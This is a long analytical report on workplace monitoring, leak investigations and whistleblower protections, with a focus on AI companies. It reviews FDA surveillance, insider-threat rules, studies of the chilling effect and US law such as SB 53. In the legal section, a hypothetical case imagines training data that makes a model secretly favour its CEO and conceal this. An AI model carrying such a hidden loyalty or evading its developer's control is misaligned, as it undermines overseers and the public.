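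In April 2010 the FDA began monitoring the scientists it suspected. Its software took screenshots in rapid succession and captured five whistleblowers' emails to members of Congress, according to AP's *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014). Grassley said that because the FDA let staff check personal email at work, it also collected passwords to their private accounts and their messages to lawyers. POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, found that the FDA had also captured its correspondence with the scientists. The New York Times reported in July 2012 that the operation had produced about 80,000 pages of records, which became public after a contractor mistakenly posted them online.

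In a Republican-led congressional inquiry, staff working for Grassley and Representative Darrell Issa concluded that the surveillance was "not lawful, to the extent that it monitored communications with Congress" or with the Office of Special Counsel, as BioCentury's *Congressional report* quotes them. The inspector general responsible for the FDA instead found that managers had reasonable grounds to worry about a leak, but should have considered the law and less intrusive methods before they started monitoring. House Democrats cited his findings in the FDA's defence.

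These conclusions are compatible, because an agency can have a good reason to look for a leaker and still read messages it has no right to read. The FDA had no policy on monitoring in 2010, and *Lawmakers’ report*, a news account of the Republican findings, states that the agency's computer security staff received no legal guidance on limiting what they collected.

The congressional staff also asked why investigating a past leak required capturing what the scientists were writing in real time. According to the House Oversight Committee, FDA managers and technicians could not clearly explain this. Real-time monitoring was better suited to finding out what the scientists would do next, and it showed managers the scientists' complaints about them.

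The surveillance began before the Insider Threat Program existed, so the program did not cause it. But the surveillance can still be used to test the safeguards that came later.

| Safeguard | Would it have stopped the FDA? |
|---|---|
| Section 7(e) of the 2011 order | Probably not, because it governs programmes set up under the order, and this was an ordinary leak inquiry |
| Presidential Policy Directive 19 | No, since it mainly protects intelligence staff and people with clearances |
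| Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act | Not directly, because it offers remedies for retaliation and doesn't regulate monitoring |
| Office of Special Counsel guidance | Perhaps, if managers had followed it, but it carried no penalty |
| The FDA's own interim policy of September 2013 | Perhaps, because someone must now authorize monitoring in writing |

Federal law had protected employees' right to contact Congress since 1912. The FDA's managers breached that protection, apparently without noticing. A rule that someone must apply before the monitoring software starts would probably have helped more than another right to complain afterwards. Grassley proposed rules of that kind, such as separating whistleblowers' messages from the rest, limiting who could see them and never passing them to the official accused of wrongdoing.

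### Polygraphs, leak hunts and AI since 2025

The Trump administration that took office in January 2025 searched for leakers more openly. In March Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary at the time, said her department had identified two employees who had revealed its immigration operations. The department was also giving staff polygraph tests. That month the Pentagon's chief of staff, Joe Kasper, ordered a leak investigation and wrote that it would include polygraphs.

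In April the Pentagon fired three senior aides to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. They denied leaking and said in a joint statement that nobody had told them exactly what they were accused of leaking. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 made a similar complaint.

Tests meant to find leakers could easily be used to test loyalty. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the FBI had used polygraphs to ask some senior employees whether they had criticized its director, Kash Patel. Criticizing a boss is neither a leak nor an insider threat under the 2012 policy. An employee who has answered that question would have good reason to doubt that a complaint about Patel would stay confidential.

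Polygraphs are also a poor way to screen a large workforce. In 2003 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test that caught eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If examiners set the test to fail only about 40 innocent people, it would miss eight of the spies. The committee thought polygraphs were more useful, though still far from perfect, for questions about a specific incident, the kind asked in most leak inquiries.

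Other steps made it riskier to talk to reporters. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a policy that had largely prevented prosecutors from seizing journalists' records in leak cases. Her memo condemned disclosures that "undermine President Trump's policies" as well as those that harm the public. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her devices while investigating a systems administrator at a government contractor. Prosecutors had charged him with unlawfully keeping classified information. Natanson covered the federal workforce and had written that she had more than 1,000 government sources, most of whom had no connection to his case.

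The reports about AI are harder to assess. In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Trump appointees had told some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to monitor staff for language hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team, but this left open whether anyone was reading messages. In July the Washington Post reported that a group working for Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had sought emails and chat logs from the largest spy agencies and planned to use AI to search them for efforts to undermine the administration's agenda.

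Neither report establishes how far the plans went or that anybody lost a job because of them. If they are accurate, the goal had shifted from detecting unauthorized disclosure to detecting disagreement. The government already had the messages, the signed agreements and the warning banners, and cheap language models now made it possible to review all the messages.

Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 and the head of the Office of Special Counsel the following month, all of whom were supposed to check such abuses. Both parties have had reason to complain about how agencies treat insiders. In *Whistleblowers Accounts Prove Dark Reality of Yearslong Weaponization*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's Republican leaders list allegations that, before Trump's return to office, FBI officials used clearance reviews to punish conservatives and employees who had reported misconduct.

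### Contractors and AI companies

Since November 30, 2016, private US companies cleared by the government to hold or use classified information have also had to run insider-threat programmes. The rule is now part of the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. Each company must appoint a senior official to lead the programme, train staff who hold clearances, monitor activity on its classified systems, and gather and report information that suggests a threat. It must also report significant adverse information about cleared staff to the government.

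AI companies are taking on more such work. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, with some involvement by its own cleared staff.

The rule does not require an AI company to monitor its whole workforce in this way. If 60 of its 5,000 employees hold clearances, its formal duties mainly concern those 60. But once the company has hired investigators and connected its personnel, badge and network records, extending the system to the other 4,940 would cost little. An executive could also present the wider system as something the government expects.

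If a company reports a cleared employee as a possible threat after a dispute with her managers, and the government suspends her clearance, other companies may be unable to hire her for classified work. Since 2018 the law has protected intelligence agencies' contractors from clearance reprisals, but she would have to show that the company's report was a reprisal.

If the engineer with the buried test result had been working on a model for a classified network, and the memo were classified, giving it to a journalist could be a crime. Her company could call the FBI without deciding whether she was right. But she could take the memo to the Pentagon's inspector general, who has legal power to demand documents from the company. Most AI company staff can't report a dangerous test to anyone with that power.

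The arrangement helps least if the company's leaders are plotting with the government officials they work for. The top manager, usually the chief executive, appoints the official who runs the insider-threat programme. The manager must normally hold a clearance, so the programme covers him too, but the official who would have to report him is his own employee. Government inspectors visit cleared companies mainly to check that they are protecting classified information, so a company could pass an inspection while its insider-threat team was looking for the engineer.

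## Does monitoring deter people from reporting wrongdoing?

Nobody seems to have published a study that directly measures whether workplace monitoring stops employees from reporting wrongdoing. Such a study would have to compare how often similar monitored and unmonitored workers report the wrongdoing they see. The large literature on electronic monitoring focuses on stress, satisfaction and output. Ravid et al. (2022) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people but did not include reporting wrongdoing among the outcomes.

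Monitoring would deter an employee from reporting wrongdoing if it made her expect to be identified and then punished, and if that expectation kept her quiet. The indirect evidence is good that punishment keeps people quiet and fairly good that fear of identification does, but it is thin on whether ordinary monitoring creates that fear.

### The price of losing a job

When a US state raises its unemployment benefits, workers there lose less income if they are fired. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties, so many of the extra complaints must have had merit. The effect appeared mainly in firms with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. "Monitoring" here seems to mean oversight of the firm, not surveillance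 of its staff.

*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* estimates that a law completely preventing whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9%. This figure extrapolates from changes in benefits to a world without retaliatory dismissal. It appears in an undated abstract, apparently of an earlier version of the paper, and the later abstract omits it.

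If the estimate is right, fear of dismissal prevents about 27% of the complaints people would otherwise make (1 − 1/1.369). In the earlier example of twenty people who share a secret, that reduction would lower the chance of at least one disclosure from 64% to 52%, whereas the example assumed a fall to 18%.

But these are ordinary workplace safety complaints. An AI engineer with $2 million of shares at stake has more to lose than most of the workers in these data, and she would be accusing her own chief executive.

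Legal protection seems to matter too. Many states began to forbid employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that this rule substantially reduced injuries, and that its spread explains 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. The effect may come partly from compensation claims and partly from employers making workplaces safer because they knew staff could now complain.

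The closest parallel to repurposing involves immigration. Secure Communities, a US programme unrelated to workplace safety, checked the fingerprints of people in local police custody against immigration records. In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson (2021) report that when counties joined the programme, complaints to safety regulators fell substantially at workplaces with Hispanic workers, and injuries there rose. They think employers took less care over safety because workers had become less willing to complain.

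That programme deterred people from reporting to a different agency about a different subject, and it may have done so without anyone intending it. Fear of deportation is much stronger than fear of a security team, so the effect may be smaller in an office. But the programme shows that rules written for one purpose can suppress reports about unrelated matters.

### Being identifiable

The best experiment on fear of identification comes from Bangladesh. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a large clothing manufacturer that wanted to know how common harassment was. According to their VoxDev summary, they surveyed 2,245 workers about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by their direct supervisors, and randomly assigned each worker to one of two kinds of questioning.

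Some workers simply answered the questions. For the others, the researchers used "hard garbling", in which the system automatically records a random subset of answers as complaints. Suppose it does this to 20% of answers and that 5.9% of workers have something to report. About 24.7% of the answers will then be complaints, because 20% + 80% × 5.9% = 24.7%. Anyone who saw a particular worker's complaint could be only about 24% sure that she had made it herself. But the researchers can still work out the true rate for the whole factory, since

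true rate = (recorded rate − *g*) / (1 − *g*),

where *g* is the share of answers that the system turns into complaints.

In the later version of their paper, Boudreau and colleagues report that garbling raised reports of physical harassment by 290%, of sexual harassment by 271% and of threats by 45%. The table applies those increases to the rates under direct questioning. Its last column assumes that the garbled survey counted everyone who had been harassed or threatened.

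| Behaviour by a supervisor | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Workers reporting it with garbling | Share of cases that direct questions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.9% | 26% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 6.7% | 27% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 14.4% | 69% |

By these figures, nearly three-quarters of the workers who had experienced physical or sexual harassment did not disclose it when asked directly. Because workers got one survey or the other at random, differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap.

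An access log does the opposite of garbling because it ties an act more firmly to a person. If doubt about who complained makes people much more willing to complain, removing that doubt might well make them less willing.

In the same experiment, removing the workers' team identifiers from their answers did not significantly increase reporting, which weakens this inference. An employer that did no more than keep fewer identifying records might therefore see little change in reporting, perhaps because staff wouldn't notice or wouldn't believe it. The workers were also answering a caller's questions, whereas a whistleblower has to come forward unprompted and wants to be believed. Complaints that are each only 24% likely to be genuine can help estimate how common wrongdoing is in a factory, but one such complaint would be weak evidence against two executives.

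People can also fear being identified where no software is involved. Several respondents in *Workplace bullying, speak-up climate and perceived patient safety compromise among radiographers*, which covers the United Kingdom, said that anonymity was hard to keep in small departments. "People are scared to report because everyone knows who raised the concern," one wrote. Monitoring probably adds little to the fear in such a department, but it could add more in a company of thousands, where a careful employee might otherwise expect to stay anonymous.

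### What monitoring does to staff

Monitoring seems to make work slightly more unpleasant. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* and found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress and −0.10 between monitoring and job satisfaction. A correlation of 0.11 is small. If half of a workforce were monitored, roughly 55 of every 100 monitored people would be in the more stressed half, against 45 of every 100 others. They found no relationship between monitoring and performance, although improving performance is the usual reason for monitoring.

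In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, a preliminary version of their synthesis, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) found a correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress. The correlation with feeling that the employer had invaded one's privacy was larger, at 0.34, but it rests on four samples. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64, from almost nothing to a very strong relationship. The researchers also found that staff had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive.

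Employees who feel stressed or that their privacy has been invaded may still report wrongdoing, and those who resent their employer might even be more willing to expose it. Siegel and colleagues found a small positive correlation (0.09) between monitoring and "counterproductive work behavior", meaning voluntary acts that break the organization's norms. Giving a memo to a journalist would fit that definition.

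*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey and an experiment. In the survey of more than 100 US employees, those who were monitored were more likely to steal office equipment, ignore instructions and deliberately work slowly. In the experiment, 200 other employees did a series of tasks in which they had a chance to cheat, and half were told they were under electronic surveillance. Those told they were monitored cheated more, though fair treatment reduced the difference. The article is a popular account of the research and gives no effect sizes.

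Thiel and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that monitored participants were more likely to think that whoever oversaw the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. This shift in responsibility might also reduce reporting, even among people who aren't afraid. An engineer who notices a strange permission in a heavily monitored company could reasonably assume that the security team has seen and dealt with it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it is easy to confuse with fear because either would keep her silent.

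*Cleaning House* reports a different result at 392 restaurants after their owners installed software that detects theft by staff. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing employees changed their behaviour rather than because owners replaced them. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can stop a specific act when staff know that the employer will detect and punish it.

The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Vague surveillance may cause resentment and minor rule-breaking, while monitoring aimed at a specific act can deter that act. Monitoring who prints sensitive files would probably deter some people from printing them, whatever their reasons. It might also lead them to photograph a screen, as Haugen did, or to rely on memory. So a fall in printing would be weak evidence that fewer people were disclosing information.

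Some employers keep their monitoring secret, so it has no deterrent effect. One manager interviewed for *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of how workers resist surveillance, tracked her construction company's vehicles by GPS but did not tell her staff because she thought knowing would make them anxious. Open monitoring is fairer and staff prefer it, but it also gives would-be whistleblowers specific reasons to fear being caught.

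### Surveillance and speech outside the office

Millions of people learned from Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 that the US government was collecting far more data about internet use than they had known, which let researchers compare behavior before and after. In 2016 the legal scholar Jon Penney published a study of monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, from the start of 2012 to August 2014. Views dropped sharply after June 2013, by 20% to 30% depending on the comparison, and the longer-term trend turned downwards.

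That evidence is better than a survey because it shows what people did, and the drop came among people with no special reason to think anyone was watching them in particular. But a reader who skips an article gives up very little, while an employee who has found evidence of a crime has a much stronger reason to go ahead and much more to lose.

Also in 2016, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff published an experiment with 255 people. She reminded some of them about government surveillance, then asked how willing they would be to give a political opinion online. The reminder made people less willing to voice a view they thought unpopular, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. If offices work the same way, monitoring that staff accept as reasonable could silence more people than monitoring they consider unjustified. Whether they do is very uncertain, because she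 measured people's stated willingness to post an opinion rather than whether they would report wrongdoing at work.

The evidence closest to whistleblowing in this group comes from interviews with 46 journalists in *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), by Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. Many said that government sources had become more reluctant to talk, even about unclassified matters. They attributed this to surveillance and leak prosecutions, and some also to the Insider Threat Program. The journalists knew their sources well enough to notice such a change, but they were describing other people's motives, and prosecutions could have frightened those sources even without monitoring.

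### Fear and silence

Fear is common both among people who report wrongdoing and among those who don't. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against discipline, surveyed about 42,000 federal staff in 2010. About 11% had seen wrongdoing in the previous year. About a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them.

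Yet fear of reprisal mattered less to the respondents as a group than whether the agency would act on the report, and whether reporting might save lives mattered more still. IZA World of Labor, an economics reference site, likewise lists not knowing the procedure and expecting that nothing will happen among the reasons people stay silent. Staff who think reporting is pointless might therefore stay silent even if their employer removed all its monitoring.

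Corporate surveys are harder to interpret. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, the share of US employees who reported misconduct they had seen rose from 69% in 2017 to 86% in 2020. Among those who reported it, the share who said they had suffered retaliation rose from 44% to 79%. Demand for monitoring software more than doubled in April 2020, according to Thiel and colleagues.

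Monitoring, retaliation and reporting therefore all seem to have risen together, whereas a simple chilling effect would be expected to reduce reporting. But the pandemic also gave people new dangers to report and changed how and where they worked, and the figures can't separate these causes.

Answers about hypothetical cases may also mislead, probably by understating fear. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) compared hypothetical with real whistleblowing decisions among 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Broadly the same factors mattered in both, but people underestimated how strongly retaliation would affect them. A survey in which 80% of staff say that monitoring would not stop them from reporting a crime therefore offers little reassurance.

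Employees may judge the risk of reporting more by what happens to colleagues than by any policy. In *Breaking the silence*, a study of workplace mistreatment, an employee describes a colleague who reported a supervisor's verbal abuse. The supervisor suffered no consequences, but "every small mistake was documented" for the colleague, who then missed a promotion. The employee adds, "After that, nobody reports anything." Monitoring would have made that documentation easier. Nearly everyone's records contain some small breach, so an employee may worry less about being identified through the logs than about her employer using them to justify dismissing her.

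The evidence on AI company staff is mostly testimony, such as the reported fears of Korbak's former colleagues, and people's choices, such as the 267 anonymous entries on *Pacing the Frontier*. Neither shows whether people feared monitoring in particular or their employer in general.

### Why silence is hard to count

Suppose a company's employees see 100 serious breaches a year and report 30. The company starts reading their messages, and the next year they report 18. Its head of security could argue that monitoring had cut the number of breaches to 60 and that staff still reported 30% of them. A critic could argue that there were still 100 breaches and that staff now reported only 18% of them. The number of reports fits both explanations, and the restaurant study makes the first quite plausible.

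Only an independent count of the breaches could decide between them. Grittner and Johnson had such a count, because injuries are recorded even when nobody complains. A fraud sometimes leaves a record years later, when the company collapses. A concealed safety test or a secret loyalty may leave no record until the harm is done.

Studying whistleblowers doesn't solve this problem either, because it leaves out people who decided to keep quiet. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos used lawsuits, a professional networking site and background checks to examine the costs for up to 1,168 people who had sued firms accused of defrauding the government, a very large sample for this subject.

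Comparing monitored companies with unmonitored ones would also be unreliable. A company that has just had a leak is more likely to buy monitoring software, so monitored companies may have more leaks to begin with. Banks monitor staff messages partly because regulators require it, and they also have compliance departments that take reports. Either pattern could hide a real chilling effect. Secretive companies, however, may both monitor and punish more, so a comparison could wrongly attribute the effects of punishment to monitoring.

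Given this evidence, monitoring probably deters some reports when employees know about it and connect it with punishment. The size of the effect is unknown, and it could easily be smaller than the effect of seeing one colleague dismissed.

### Records that help a whistleblower

Some effects of monitoring could encourage reporting. In Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022), Johnathan Williams, a manager at a Wyoming truck stop whose employer monitors him, says monitoring gives him "that sense of security." If the time clock fails to record his arrival, other records can prove he was at work.

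Logs might help the engineer in the same way. They could show that both executives opened the test result on the day they told staff to leave it out, and that she reported it to a director two weeks before her dismissal. If she trusted that the logs would be kept, she would have less need to copy anything herself.

But she would have to believe that someone other than the executives could get the logs. Williams's employer had no reason to hide when he arrived, but hers might delete the records or hand over only the parts that hurt her. Researchers do not seem to have studied whether employees expect such records to help them, and adding the question to an existing survey would cost little.

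### A study that could settle the question

A good test would be randomized, as the Bangladeshi one was. Researchers could ask a few large employers that were about to buy monitoring software to divide their teams into three groups by lottery. The first group would carry on as before. The second would get software that reads messages and file records, and managers would clearly tell them so. The third would get the same software, set to skip anything sent to a regulator, a lawyer or an outside hotline, and an independent auditor would check that it did. The third group matters because *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, recommends more focused monitoring, and nobody knows whether such exceptions would restore people's willingness to report.

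The researchers would then need some wrongdoing whose frequency they knew, which they could plant themselves. For example, an employee might come across a safety record that appeared to have been altered, and the researchers would see whether she reported it. RAND has already suggested occasional integrity tests to catch dishonest staff, and this would use the same method to test whether honest staff speak up. An ethics board would have to approve the deception, no real colleague should come under suspicion, and the researchers would have to explain everything afterwards.

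If 30% of people in the first group reported the planted problem, about 120 people per group would usually be enough to detect a fall to 15%, and about 860 to detect a fall to 24%. (These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and the usual 5% significance threshold.) Assigning whole teams might double these numbers, because teammates influence one another. Real reports of grave wrongdoing would be too rare to use instead. If one employee in 1,000 made such a report each year, detecting a fall by half would take about 47,000 people in each group, far more than OpenAI employs.

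A garbled phone survey, which randomly changes some answers to protect respondents, could be run before and after to estimate how much wrongdoing staff had seen. The researchers should also ask staff whether they thought the software would identify them. If the second group reported less than the first but was no more likely to expect identification, fear would be the wrong explanation, and it would be more plausible that staff assumed someone else already knew.

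Regulators could run a less expensive study using records they already hold. They could compare safety or fraud complaints about contractors with and without access to classified information, before and after the 2016 rule on insider-threat programmes took effect for those with access. Injury records would help them check how much there was to complain about. A small difference would be hard to interpret, because many cleared companies already monitored their staff and the rule mainly concerned classified systems. A large difference would be the first direct evidence on whether monitoring deters reporting.

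Even the better study would measure only how people respond to an altered safety record. Researchers couldn't ethically convince participants that their chief executive was planning a coup. Someone who believed that might ignore every risk to herself or be more frightened than anyone in the experiment.

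## What the law allows employers to do in the United States and Europe

The law can affect a would-be whistleblower's decision by limiting what her employer may read and whom it may punish. US law mostly limits whom employers may punish, while European law limits both, with gaps.

A hypothetical case shows how the rules work. A researcher at an AI company in San Francisco notices that somebody has added examples to the training data for the company's next model. The examples teach it to favour the chief executive and hide that it does so. She asks a colleague about them on Slack, copies the examples and one of the chief executive's emails, and sends both to California's attorney general. When the attorney general's office questions the company, the company realises that someone has disclosed information. Its security team reads a year of her work messages and asks her to unlock her personal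 phone. She refuses, and the company fires her for mishandling confidential information.

### Reading work messages

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to intercept other people's messages and lets victims sue. But its exceptions cover most of the monitoring an employer would want to do. One party's consent is enough, and companies usually have new staff accept a monitoring policy. A business that runs its own message system may monitor it to protect its property. The Act also exempts service providers from its restrictions on accessing stored messages.

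In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court applied that last exemption to an insurer that had searched an agent's old emails on its own server. The insurer suspected him of approaching its competitors. He said it had really dismissed him for complaining about it to state authorities. The dispute over motive did not affect his privacy claim. The researcher would have the same problem, because the exemption applies whether a chief executive is looking for a spy or for the person who reported him.

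Employees have some protection when they write to a lawyer. In *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), New Jersey's supreme court protected emails that an employee had sent her lawyer through a private webmail account on a company laptop. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court refused to protect emails that an employee had sent her lawyer from her work account after her employer had warned staff that it might inspect their email. If an employee asks a lawyer for advice from a work address, the company can probably read the question and use it in court.

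Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers who monitor electronic communications to tell their staff. New York's fine for a first offence is $500. Giving notice does not limit what the employer may read. Connecticut also lets employers skip the notice when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that an employee is breaking the law or violating the employer's legal rights, and most leak investigations would meet that condition.

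The US National Labor Relations Act bars employers from spying on non-supervisory staff who organize over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. In 2022 the labor board's general counsel proposed treating intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal if it would discourage such organizing. Her acting successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and for most of that year the board had too few members to decide cases. Parrish's withdrawn claims against Apple are part of the same shift. The researcher would gain little from stricter enforcement, since her question on Slack was about a model's loyalties, not working conditions.

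### Her phone and the tool that picked her name

California's Labor Code forbids employers to ask staff for their personal social media, which the statute defines to include text messages, email and online accounts. The ban therefore seems to cover the researcher's Signal chats. But an employer may request material that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, provided that it uses the material only for that investigation. OpenAI could probably rely on this exception for its requests to the three researchers in 2026.

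The exception preserves a right to request, so a lawyer could argue that an employee may refuse without being punished. A company could answer that it fired her for obstructing an inquiry, and she would be disputing this after she had lost her job.

California's privacy regulations may apply if software drew up the list of suspects. They took effect on January 1, 2026, but employers that already use automated tools for important decisions, including dismissals, have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on those tools. Employers must tell staff before using such a tool, explain on request how it reached its result, and let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

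The rules apply only when a tool replaces human judgment or comes close to it. They don't cover a tool whose output goes to a security chief who understands it, looks at other evidence and has the authority to disagree. The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI reportedly uses to find leakers would therefore fall outside the rules, at least if somebody properly checks its list of names. An older right may be more useful to the researcher. Since 2023, California employees have been able to ask their employer for the personal information it holds about them, and the employer normally has 45 days to answer.

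### OpenAI's exit agreements and the SEC

Contracts can silence people without any monitoring. OpenAI's exit agreement, for example, included a promise never to criticize the company. After Vox published the agreement's terms in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel the shares they had already earned, and released most of them from that promise.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required employees to give up whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and contained no exception for reporting securities violations. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed its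 non-disparagement terms. The SEC has not publicly announced a penalty.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, a 2011 rule that forbids actions that impede people from contacting the SEC about possible securities violations. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and the SEC doesn't have to show that a contract stopped anyone from coming forward. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be dismissed for discussing the investigations without permission. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm paid $18 million over agreements with its clients.

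The SEC has applied the rule to surveillance at least once. In 2022 it penalized David Hansen, a co-founder of the technology company NS8, over his treatment of an employee who had complained that the company was inflating its customer numbers. According to the SEC, Hansen helped cut off the employee's access to company systems, then used an administrator's account to get into the employee's work computer and obtain the passwords to the employee's personal email and social media. Hansen paid about $97,500. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, arguing that the order didn't show how any of this had hindered the employee from talking to the SEC.

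Hansen's case is the closest in the US to the researcher's, because an executive used an administrator's powers against someone who had reported a real fraud. But only the SEC can enforce the rule, and only for reports about securities. The researcher's report could probably qualify, since a chief executive who secretly takes control of a company's most valuable product is likely to be deceiving its investors. If she had also sent her evidence to the SEC, she could have sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 for double her lost pay. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited that right to people who had reported to the SEC before the retaliation.

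The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives employees of listed companies another route, and it also protects internal reports of fraud against shareholders. It has covered Anthropic's employees since the company went public in November 2026.

### Taking the evidence with her

The company could also sue the researcher for stealing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or to outside safety groups such as METR.

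This immunity also doesn't stop the company from firing her, and it doesn't excuse unlawful access to the files. It doesn't guarantee a short lawsuit either. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The judge let the case proceed because the court did not yet have evidence of what he had taken or why.

Courts have sometimes been more lenient with people who copy documents for a regulator. Charles Erhart, an auditor at a San Diego bank, took internal files and reported suspected violations to the bank's regulators. The bank sued him, and he sued the bank for retaliation. In 2022, seven years after he lost his job, a jury awarded him $1.5 million.

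### SB 53 and a covert power grab

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the first US whistleblower rules written for AI companies. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer of the most powerful models may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate.

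It isn't clear that the researcher is a covered employee, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read this definition to include anyone who works on information security, or only the few safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. Early drafts were broader, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed them. Contractors are mostly excluded, though Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says a good lawyer could argue for including some.

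Under the definitions published on FindLaw, the danger must also be a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

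A power grab isn't on the list, and it fits badly under each heading. If the chief executive directs the model's crimes, the model has human oversight, and LawAI concludes that a cyberattack or killing ordered by a human falls outside the law, whatever its scale. The researcher's best argument would be that a model secretly loyal to the chief executive evades its developer's control, because the developer is the company. The company would reply that a model which obeys its chief executive has hardly evaded its control. No court seems to have decided the point. The researcher would also have to foresee 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and a quiet takeover might involve neither. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, an exclusion that plotters with allies there could try to use.

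She has better routes in the same state's law.

| What she reports | Who is protected | Does a covert power grab fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic risk, under SB 53 | Covered employees | Doubtful |
| A breach of SB 53 itself | Any employee | Yes, if the plot broke the company's published safety framework or made its public statements about catastrophic risk false |
| A breach of any other law, under the older section 1102.5 | Any employee | Yes, once she has reasonable cause to suspect a crime or fraud |

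SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes by insiders and outsiders. If the chief executive bypassed those protections, the company probably broke the law, and any employee may report that to the attorney general. This route exists only at companies that meet the law's definition of "large", which requires both enormous computing power and more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026, LawAI counted only one known large developer, OpenAI. The law had been in force for less than a month, so the count will have changed as companies trained larger models.

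So the researcher is probably protected, because her evidence points at least to fraud. A colleague who had noticed only an odd permission, and could not yet name a law anyone had broken, would be in a much weaker position unless she was a covered employee, and she is the person a plotter would most want to stop early.

If the company retaliates, the state can fine it up to $10,000 per violation, a sum LawAI calls meagre for companies of this size. The researcher's own lawsuit matters more, because a court can order temporary relief, such as reinstatement, while the case is pending. The court needs reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing, though it may still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

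### The bill that Grassley tried to fast-track

No U.S. federal law specifically protects private-sector employees who report AI dangers. In May 2025, Senators Grassley, Coons and four others introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would protect current and former employees and contractors. It would cover reports of any breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

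That standard sets no minimum death toll and isn't limited to a list of disasters, and a plot to seize power would surely count as a danger to national security. An employee could report to a regulator, the Justice Department, Congress or someone inside the company. If the company punished her, she would complain to the Labor Department, and she could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. She could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

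But the bill protects only a "lawful act", so the company could still argue that the researcher broke the law by copying the files. The bill does not protect reports to journalists or address what an employer may read while looking for the person who reported.

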